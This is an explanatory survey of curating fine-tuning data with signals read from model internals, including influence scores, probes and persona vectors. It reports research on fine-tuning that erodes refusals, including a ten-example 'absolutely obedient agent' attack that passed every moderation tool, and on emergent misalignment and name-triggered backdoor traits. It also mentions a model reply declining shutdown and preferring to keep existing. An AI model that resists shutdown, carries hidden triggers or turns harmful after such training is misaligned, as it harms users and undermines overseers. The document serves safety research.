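# Curating fine-tuning data with signals read from model internals

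## What is being curated, and with what

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A company might do it to turn a general model into a tutor, and a model developer does it to teach a raw model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Curating the data means deciding which examples go in, how much each one counts and what answer each one teaches. People usually decide by looking at the text, but researchers have also begun to use the numbers the model computes while processing an example, or the change to its weights that training on the example would cause.

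The Alpaca dataset shows why text alone may not be enough to curate fine-tuning data. It holds about 52,000 instructions with answers, nearly all of them everyday requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on it for one pass. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models.

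Those two models are now outdated, and results for newer ones are mixed. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful answers on the DirectHarm4 test set rose from 11% to 61.75%. The rate for the slightly older Llama 3 8B rose only from 12.75% to 23.75%. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no change in Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 1.01 to 1.13 on a 1-to-5 harm scale. They used 1,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca and different test prompts, whereas DirectHarm4 consists of categories chosen because fine-tuned models tend to fail on them. These differences probably account for much of the gap. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B after fine-tuning on a different dataset, the school maths problems of GSM8K, though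 openly harmful data caused larger losses.

A text filter has little to remove here. When Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful prompts and answers, over the cleaned Alpaca, it flagged 0.6% of the examples. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) had shown that a few Alpaca examples cause most of the damage to a model's safety, and Llama Guard flagged none of the 100 that the paper had picked out. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that such filters are designed to catch clearly harmful content, and these examples contain none. Training examples that make the model more willing to carry out harmful requests are called safety-degrading examples, whether or not they look harmful.

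This is a different problem from having a weak filter, which a better filter can fix. Qi and colleagues also ran the moderation tools of 2023 over 100 openly harmful instructions. OpenAI's tool flagged 17, Perspective 4 and Detoxify 6, while GPT-4 as a judge flagged all 100. But they then wrote ten examples that teach the model to answer as an "absolutely obedient agent", with no toxic vocabulary, and every tool passed them, including GPT-4. After ten passes over those examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst grade to 87.3% of the harmful instructions, up from zero. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) concludes that damage from benign data is much harder to prevent than an attack with overtly harmful data.

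A related failure, emergent misalignment, is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data that really is flawed, but only in one narrow respect. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on some 6,000 Python requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect from wrong advice about health, law or cars. When asked for ways to make money quickly, their GPT-4o tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot when checking data by eye.

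The two failures are not entirely distinct. Fine-tuning on Alpaca makes a model more willing to do harmful things on request, while an emergently misaligned model does them unprompted. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, consider the earlier finding about benign data a related phenomenon and suspect that forgetting contributes to both, as new training overwrites some of the safety training. They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers induced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree.

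### What training does with an example

In supervised fine-tuning, an example is a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. The prompt usually has two parts, a system prompt s with standing instructions and a user message u, and the target response is a. Qi and colleagues write the objective as a search for the change Δθ in the model's weights θ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

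over the m examples. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the target response, which it builds up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model gives the next target token a probability of 0.1, that token contributes 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it contributes 0.69. So training pushes up the probability of the target text, and that is all it does.

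That sum includes no prompts from outside the dataset, so it doesn't measure whether the model still refuses to write a phishing email after training on a thousand cooking questions. Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens refusals. The model may forget its earlier safety training, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

The other common kind of fine-tuning learns from comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt x with one accepted response y⁺ and one rejected response y⁻. Older methods first trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then trained the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and minimises, for each pair,

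$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x;\theta')}{p(y^{+}\mid x;\theta)} - \log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x;\theta')}{p(y^{-}\mid x;\theta)}\right]\right)$$

where θ is a frozen copy of the starting weights, θ′ the weights in training, σ a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Each fraction measures how much likelier a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the accepted response gains on the rejected one. A pair therefore teaches the contrast between its two responses, and swapping their labels reverses the lesson.

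### What there is to measure inside the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it represents the token as a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the running total from the layers before, so later activations include what earlier layers computed. A training example with 200 tokens has thousands of activations, and a curator needs to condense them. For the activation-based version of their method, He and colleagues keep only the activation for the response's last token at the final layer. In DataShield, Zhang and colleagues average the activations of the response tokens at one chosen layer.

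Some properties of text seem to vary along a single direction in the space of activations, a fixed vector along which the property increases or decreases. DataShield's method for finding a compliance direction is typical. It starts with 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracts the average activation over the refusals from the average over the harmful answers. Projecting a new activation onto the result, by multiplying matching entries and summing the products, measures how far towards compliance it lies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into model internals, includes a caution that applies to every method built on directions. A direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and there may be others that nobody has found.

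A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adds a constant, and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and training on labelled examples gave a compliance probe the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and the constant −0.5. For an example with activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags this example. For a second example with activation (0.5, 1.0, 1.0), the sum is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the probe does not flag it. The three weights are a direction, so a linear probe differs from a direction mostly in how the numbers are found.

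A probe's accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by picking up something merely correlated with the property. For example, a compliance probe trained on long harmful answers and short refusals might partly detect length, and a curator who filtered with it would then throw out long answers.

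Unlike a direction or a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to name the property first. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and nearly all features are at zero for any one token. The OpenAI study of emergent misalignment used a dictionary of 2.1 million features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, mainly by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so the labels are only as accurate as that interpretation.

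Gradients answer another question. An activation describes what the model computes when it processes an example; the gradient describes what training on the example would do to the model. Formally it lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss on the example changes with that weight. One step of plain gradient descent on an example z changes the weights from θ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

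where ℓ is the loss and η a small step size. He and colleagues accordingly treat the gradient as a description of the example itself: two examples are alike if they would push the weights the same way, however different they look on the page. The price is size. A 7-billion-parameter model has a gradient with 7 billion entries for every example, and computing it takes a backward pass through the network on top of the forward pass that activations need. Gradients are also the raw material for many influence scores, which estimate how a measured behaviour would change if an example got more or less weight in training.

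### What a curator can do with a score

Whatever its source, a measurement becomes a curation signal once it yields one number per example and somebody acts on that number. There are four things to do with it, and they are easiest to see if the training loss is written with a weight wᵢ in front of each example:

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(u_i, a_i)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1. Dropping examples sets the weight of the worst-scoring ones to 0 and leaves the rest at 1. In one of its set-ups, DataShield ranks 10,000 examples, drops the worst fifth and trains on the other 8,000.

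Selecting a subset also assigns each example a zero or a one, but the curator fixes a budget, say 1,000 examples, and takes the ones that rank highest. If the subset is small, the score has to be right about the examples that remain, since the model trains on nothing else, whereas dropping only requires it to be right about the worst examples. Researchers also select subsets for diagnosis. He et al. picked the examples that looked most damaging and trained on them to see what happened.

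Reweighting adjusts how much each example influences training. SEAL, which Zhang and colleagues use as a comparison in DataShield, trains a separate ranker to give more weight to examples that teach behavior consistent with safety and less to those that work against it. A wrong score does less harm because no example has to be removed entirely, but training the ranker takes extra computation.

Relabelling leaves the weight at 1 and changes the answer aᵢ, or swaps the accepted and rejected responses in a preference pair. It keeps the prompt, which may be the useful part. It also needs more than a score, because knowing that a label is wrong is not always enough to work out the right one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists data curation among the practical uses of studying model internals. It cites an early step in this direction by Koh and Liang,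 who in 2017 used influence functions, a way of estimating influence scores, to find mislabelled training examples.

### Curating with a signal and monitoring with it

All of this happens before or during training. Afterwards, the same measurements can be used as monitors to detect whether the trained model shows an unwanted property. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 example involving a model with a hidden harmful behaviour triggered by something in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction from pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They then projected the model's activations onto that direction to detect when the behaviour was about to appear. In the persona-features study, OpenAI researchers likewise propose tracking internal features as an early warning of misbehaviour.

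A developer who filters training data with a compliance probe needs evidence from another source to tell whether the filtering worked. Suppose she drops every example the probe flags, fine-tunes on the rest, and gets a low reading when she runs the same probe on the finished model. The model may have stayed as cautious as it was, or the remaining examples may have made it more compliant in a way the probe doesn't detect. The second outcome is a real possibility because she kept exactly the examples that the probe didn't flag.

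## Influence scores computed from gradients

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to remove the example, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 10,000 takes 10,000 training runs, and in practice many more, because even runs on the same data differ by chance. An influence score estimates this effect from an already trained model, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the idea from statistics to neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

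### Deriving the formula

Removing an example is the extreme case of giving it less weight, and small changes of weight are easy to analyse. Suppose training has found the weights θ* with the lowest average loss J over N examples. Give one example z an extra weight ε, and the best weights shift to

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; \left[J(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Each example already counts for 1/N of the average, so ε = −1/N removes z and ε = 1/N adds a second copy. The method calculates how fast the minimum moves as ε changes from zero, then extrapolates in a straight line instead of solving for the new minimum.

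At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. So for every ε,

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating by ε and then setting ε to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{*})=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{*})$$

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss with one row and one column per weight. It measures how sharply the loss curves, so multiplying by its inverse amounts to dividing by the curvature. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and an example has gradient (1, 1). A step of plain gradient descent would move both weights equally. With the inverse Hessian, the first weight moves by −0.1 per unit of ε and the second by −10, because the rest of the data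 constrains the first weight much more than the second.

A curator cares about behaviour more than about weights. The last step therefore picks a number f that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer, and applies the chain rule:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^{*})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{*})$$

Removing z should change f by about −𝓘(z)/N. With this choice of f, a positive score means the example makes the harmful answer more likely, so a curator would drop the examples with the highest scores. Some papers use the loss on an answer for f, or leave out the minus sign, so it helps to check whether high or low scores mark the harmful examples. Any loss with a gradient can replace ℓ, including the DPO loss of a preference pair.

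### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its estimate of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 4. The behaviour of interest, f, is the estimate itself, so its gradient is 1. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. The influence of the 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, and the predicted effect of removing it is −6/4 = −1.5. The actual effect is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

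This problem is simple enough to solve exactly for any ε:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=4+\frac{6\,\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The influence formula keeps 6ε and drops the denominator. At ε = −1/4, 6ε is −1.5 and the denominator is 3/4, so the full expression gives −2. The denominator is the curvature after the reweighting, which limits how far the estimate moves. Removing the 10 eliminates its pull on the estimate and also reduces the curvature by a quarter, but a first-order approximation still uses the old curvature.

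With 10,000 numbers instead of four, this error would shrink to one part in 10,000 for a single removal. It grows again when a curator removes a large share of the data. If a fifth of the numbers are removed, the real change is 25% larger than the predicted one. The ranking stays the same because every score is off by the same factor. In a language model, the curvature varies with position and direction, so the ranking can be wrong as well.

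Neural networks also violate two assumptions of the derivation. Many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so there is no single minimum, and developers stop training before they reach one. The Hessian then has zero or negative curvature in some directions, and dividing by it gives meaningless results. Grosse and colleagues instead use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping.

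Damping changes what the score estimates, though. Following Bae and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues interpret the damped score as the answer to a more local problem of how the finished model's weights would shift if z counted a little more, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data or moving far from its present weights. They tested their estimates against solutions to that problem because retraining would have taken too much computation. They left open how well the problem represents the effects of real training.

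### Making it affordable

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, too many to compute. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, EK-FAC builds one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the gradients at the outputs vary together, and treats the two as independent. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces one table of 281 trillion entries with two of 17 million each. The eigenvalue correction measures the actual size of the gradients along each direction derived from the two tables and rescales the curvature to match.

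This approximation was about as accurate as the older iterative methods and orders of magnitude faster. Grosse and colleagues ignored interactions between layers and treated the attention weights as fixed. They still had to compute a gradient for every candidate text, which for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They therefore searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences and reused each gradient for many queries. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, so computing a gradient for every candidate is much more practical.

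TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does without the Hessian. It starts from what a single training step does. If a step of size η on z changes the weights from θ to θ′, the loss on a query example z′, chosen to represent the behaviour, changes by about

$$\ell(z';\theta')-\ell(z';\theta)\approx-\eta\;\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

If the loss gradients for a training example z and a query are (2, 1) and (3, −1), their dot product is 5, and a step of size 0.01 on z lowers the query loss by about 0.05. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training. The sum measures how much the steps on z lowered the query loss, which can differ from how much removing z and retraining would raise it. If the dataset has fifty near-copies of z, removing one changes little because the model still learns the same thing from the other 49. The copies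 add curvature along their shared gradient direction, so dividing by the Hessian lowers each copy's score, while the plain dot product stays high.

A third way to save computation is to compress the gradients. The gradient of a layer is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. LoGRA, a 2024 method by Choe and colleagues, multiplies this table by a random matrix on each side, which might shrink it to 32 by 32, and stores the result for every training example. A new query then needs only one new gradient and a pass over the stored ones, and a Hessian computed in the compressed space is small enough to invert. The compression loses part of the gradient. Larger compressed tables lose less, but the Hessian grows with the square of the number of entries in the table.

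*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients further. In its most compact form, it replaces each shrunken table with the product of one column and one row, so a 32-by-32 table of 1,024 numbers is stored as 64. This retains only 30% to 38% of the gradients' squared size for GPT-2 small, and 55% to 74% for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. These savings make room for larger tables, which more than make up for the loss in many settings. For Apertus with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, preparation took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 processors before the first query.

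They also measured how much each shortcut reduces accuracy. They drew 100 random halves of GPT-2 small's training data and trained five models on each half. For each half, they used each method to predict the losses on 487 query texts by adding up the scores of the examples in that half, then compared the predictions with the actual losses using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method put the halves in exactly the right order for every query.

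| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Stored gradients or statistics | Time for all 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| Gradient products, no Hessian | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA, large tables | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, high storage | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, smaller tables | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium storage | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |

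EK-FAC is slow here because it recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. The result without the Hessian is very poor, but it comes from the final model alone, whereas TracIn would use several saved copies. The gap between gradient products and LoGRA was also much smaller in a different test on the larger OLMo 3 7B. Even so, the result counts against a common argument for dropping the Hessian, which is that a filter needs only a ranking. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Follow the Gradient* for leaving LoRIF's curvature correction out of their safety filter, but the Hessian affects the order of the examples as well as the size of their scores. Whether the shortcut is good enough depends on how models behave after training on the filtered data, which they also tested.

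### How LESS selects instruction data

The best-known use of these scores for curation is *LESS*, or low-rank gradient similarity search (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). It is designed to search a large, mixed collection of instructions for the examples that would teach one particular skill. It adapts TracIn to the way developers actually fine-tune language models.

First they train a model briefly on a random 5% of the collection, saving a copy after each of four passes. They use a random sample because the scores require a partly trained model, and the method can't select data until it has those scores. They train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additional matrices, so each gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the model has weights. They then shrink every gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random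 +1s and −1s. The dot products between the shrunken gradients usually stay close to those between the originals.

LESS makes two changes to the influence score. Developers usually train with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, and Adam sets the step for each weight using a running record of its past gradients. LESS therefore compares the query's gradient with the update Adam would make on the training example. It also divides the dot product of the two vectors by their magnitudes, which gives a cosine similarity. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be smaller for long responses. When Xia and colleagues used raw products, the selection filled up with short examples and the resulting model was markedly worse. The drawback of cosine similarity is that it ignores the size of the update an example would cause and measures only the direction.

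LESS selected from about 270,000 examples, and the target skills came from three tests: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (reading questions in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning problems). The query sets were tiny, with one example per language for TyDiQA. LESS scored each example by its highest similarity to any subject, language or problem type, and kept the top 5%. Models trained on that 5% often did better than models trained on the full collection. A small model could also choose the data for a larger one, or for one from a different family, which avoids much of the computation.

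Later comparisons have been less favourable. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples chosen from the Tulu 3 collection. LESS scored 60.0 on MMLU, 59.5 on GSM8K and 64.2 on BBH, while random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. RDS+, which compares weighted averages of activations and needs about half the computation of LESS, scored 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9. The three random subsets differed by 1.5 points on MMLU, so small gaps mean little, but LESS showed no clear advantage over random selection despite using eleven times the computation.

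Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, help explain the disagreement. They tested how a method represents examples separately from how it selects them. For each representation, they sorted the collection into ten groups by distance from the query set and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS gradients, the closer the group, the lower the trained model's loss on the query answers, as expected from the theory. With RDS+ or an ordinary text-embedding model, distance had no reliable relation to loss.

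Test scores were less reliably linked to distance. The group nearest by text embeddings beat the group nearest by LESS on four of the five tests, despite a much higher loss on the query answers. However, LESS gradients were clearly ahead on three of the five when Nayak and colleagues chose subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples and took the best match for each query in turn. The original LESS selection rule, which ranks every example by its single best match, was part of the problem, giving the highest query loss on three of the five. Random subsets caught up as the budget grew, and the link between distance and test scores weakened with newer models and a newer collection. LESS seems to help most when the selected subset is small and the model does not already have the skill being tested.

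### How accurate the scores are

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried, and gave three reasons. First, approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors that are unavoidable in models this large. Second, fine-tuning may not have converged. Third, a model's weights can change without a matching change in its behaviour, which would be a flaw in the definition of influence functions that better approximation could not fix.

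Later results suggest that the approximation matters a good deal. In the GPT-2 comparison, LoGRA's correlation with retraining rose from 0.14 to 0.31 as its stored tables grew, but even the best method reached only 0.39, on a model with 124 million parameters. The mismatch that Nayak and colleagues found between loss and test scores fits the complaint about the definition. Influence formulas predict a number such as the loss on a given answer, and a curator who wants the model to refuse more often or reason better has to assume that this number changes with the behaviour.

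*LoRIF* also contains the closest thing to a direct test. Li and colleagues took 1,024 training texts, picked 50 at random, and retrained GPT-2 small without each of them in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out chance, for 2,550 training runs in all. For a typical query, LoRIF's ranking of the 50 texts had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's had 0.36. Both rankings contain real but weak signal, even under generous conditions. The scores were averaged over 50 trained models, while a developer would normally have one. Scores of this quality can help with selecting data across a large dataset, but they are poor evidence against any one example.

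For safety, it matters more whether the scores find unsafe data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used each method to rank the conversations by influence on similar unsafe answers. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above all the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, LESS scored 0.63. They then added conversations in which someone makes a toxic request and the assistant responds safely. LESS fell to 0.37 and a simple comparison of activations fell from 0.99 to 0.59, while WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The gradient methods had ranked many of the safe responses among the unsafe examples, so a curator who relied on them would have removed some of the data that teaches the model to be safe.

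That result has limited bearing on Alpaca-style data. The unsafe examples in this test looked unsafe, unlike the damaging ones in Alpaca, so a text classifier could detect them. The benchmark does show that gradient scores easily confuse examples that share a topic and style but teach opposite behavior. Still, when Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retrained the models, the models became safer.

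### Wording and meaning

Part of the confusion arises because gradients depend on particular words. Grosse and colleagues looked for the texts that most influenced a reply in which an assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, declined and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts shared short strings with the reply and little else. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer is sorry that its crew must leave. Larger models gave more meaningful matches across many of the queries, so results from small models probably overstate the problem.

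Some earlier tests of whether a method can trace a fact to its source in the training data rewarded shared words. The source usually contains the same names as the query, so plain keyword search does very well. Jiao and colleagues removed this overlap by consistently replacing a name in the training evidence with a related but wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft. On Pythia 1B, LESS then placed half of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 38% for activation similarity and 31% for keyword search. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the best gradient method and activation similarity tied at 63%. Gradients do carry information beyond vocabulary, but with a stronger model they may not provide more than activations do.

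Word order also affects influence scores, though this effect is harder to interpret. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. When they flipped the order, the influence fell almost to zero. This may accurately reflect how language models learn, since they train to predict what comes next. For a curator, it means two examples with the same content can get very different scores.

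When the query is a single harmful answer, the influence scores also partly reflect that answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction in activation space that represents the behaviour in general, which links gradient scores to those computed from activations.

### Whether scores add up

Curators rarely remove one example at a time. To judge a group, they add up its members' scores, which assumes that each example's effect doesn't depend on which others are removed. This assumption fails even for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Removing only the 10 changes the mean by −2, and removing only the 3 changes it by +0.33, for a total of −1.67. But removing both lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5. For the pair, the influence formula gives −1.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, half the actual change.

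For large groups of real data, influence scores can still correctly predict whether removing the group will help or hurt the model. Li and colleagues ranked all 232,585 training texts of GPT-2 small by their influence on each of ten queries, then retrained the model after removing one end of each ranking. Removing the most helpful 10% raised the model's perplexity on the query, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, by 7.9, while removing the least helpful 10% lowered it by 2.7. The fall is more convincing because a model with less data also trained for fewer steps, which would normally make it worse.

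A much larger failure occurs when some examples change what others teach. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which the examples from a source with an unwanted trait all shared a distinguishing feature in their prompts, such as a name. In one experiment, the trait was answering in German, and the examples were lists of numbers containing no German. A model trained on 5,000 of these never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time on prompts with the name and never on the control prompts. More training on the original 5,000 had no such effect, so the extra training steps were not the cause.

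Their explanation is that the first dataset is ambiguous. The task and the name always appear together, so the model can associate the trait with either, and it tends to choose the task, which is more prominent. Ordinary conversations do not involve that task, so the trait does not appear in them. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, so only the name can explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues saw a smaller effect with a harmful trait. Adding clean examples to the training data raised Qwen3 8B's rate of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. They used small models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary datasets.

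They did not test influence scores, but the finding fairly clearly applies to them. The gradients and the Hessian in the formula come from a model trained on one mixture, and the score describes the effect of small changes to that mixture. An example that scores as harmless when a developer examines its source alone may be harmful in the final dataset, and a clean example may be the cause. In this case, dropping the clean examples would remove the backdoor, though a sensible reader would find nothing in their text to single them out. A developer who changes the mixture substantially therefore needs to recompute the scores on the new mixture and test the resulting model.

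## Scores computed from activations

Activations take less compute to obtain than the gradients used to calculate influence scores. If a direction in activation space tracks a trait such as flattery, the training responses whose activations lie furthest along it seem the most likely to make a model more flattering. But activations don't directly measure the effect of training, so researchers check these scores by training on the selected data.

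Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is the best-known example. It covers two small chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and focuses on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information).

### Building a direction from contrasting answers

The method starts with the name of a trait and a short description. An automated pipeline turns these into prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, and the model answers under both. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give the recipe in detail. They combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, for 100 answers per persona. A second model then graded each answer from 0 to 100, once for whether it showed the intended trait and once for coherence, and they dropped answers that fell short on either. For each remaining answer they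 averaged the activations over its tokens at one layer. As with DataShield's compliance direction, the persona vector is the difference between the two group averages:

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Here h̄⁺ is the average over answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average over answers that show its opposite. Both sets of answers are to the same questions, so the topic mostly cancels out. Any other consistent difference between the sets remains, such as a more theatrical style in the evil answers.

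The grading step makes mistakes too. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four people rated 100 responses written to show a given trait. Among the responses that a similar filter kept, 79% showed the intended trait by consensus, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite. Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of these errors. A model that refuses to act out the trait is a harder problem, because it leaves nothing to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports such refusals for 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model. These mostly involved failures by clinicians and traits close to harm, which are among the traits a safety team would want to measure.

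To check a persona vector, Anthropic added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. With the evil vector the model began to talk about unethical acts, and with the hallucination vector it made things up. This shows that the vectors affect behaviour, but not that they are the best directions for scoring data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at many points during the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. The earliest ones, from the first 0.22% of training, already steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Two directions that far apart can steer the same trait and still rank training examples quite differently.

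### Scoring a training example

Scale v to length 1, and let h(x, y) be the average activation over the tokens of response y when the model processes it after prompt x. The simplest score is the raw projection:

$$r(x,y)=v\cdot h(x,y)$$

Anthropic used the projection difference, which subtracts the projection of the answer ŷ that the model itself gives to the same prompt before fine-tuning:

$$d(x,y)=v\cdot\left[h(x,y)-h(x,\hat y)\right]$$

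Suppose a question asks what to do with a lost wallet. The training response advises keeping the cash, while the model would advise returning the wallet. Suppose also that activations had only two numbers and the evil direction were (0.6, 0.8). If the training response has activation (3, 4), its raw projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the model's own answer has activation (1, 2), its projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The difference between the two projections is 2.8.

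A second training response lies at (5, 2.5), so its projection is also 3 + 2 = 5. But its prompt asks for a villain's speech, and the model's own response already lies at (4.5, 2.75), with a projection of 2.7 + 2.2 = 4.9, so the difference is 0.1. A curator who used raw projections would treat the two examples as equally dangerous, although the second differs little from what the model already writes.

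The subtraction takes time because the model has to write an answer to every prompt. Kowal and colleagues timed three methods on 1,000 examples. Raw projections took 57 seconds, projection differences took 142 seconds, and influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. They also derive the projection difference as a rough approximation to an influence score. The subtraction adds some noise to each example's score, because the model's own answer varies from one sample to the next.

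### How well the scores predict the effect of training

Anthropic first tested the projection difference on whole datasets. The researchers built training sets that gave models unwanted traits. For example, a model trained on wrong answers to school maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. They averaged the projection difference over each dataset before training and compared the average with how strongly the trait appeared afterwards. The average predicted well which datasets would cause which traits. But these datasets were designed to change the model's character, so they probably differed more from one another than the batches of ordinary data a developer has to choose from.

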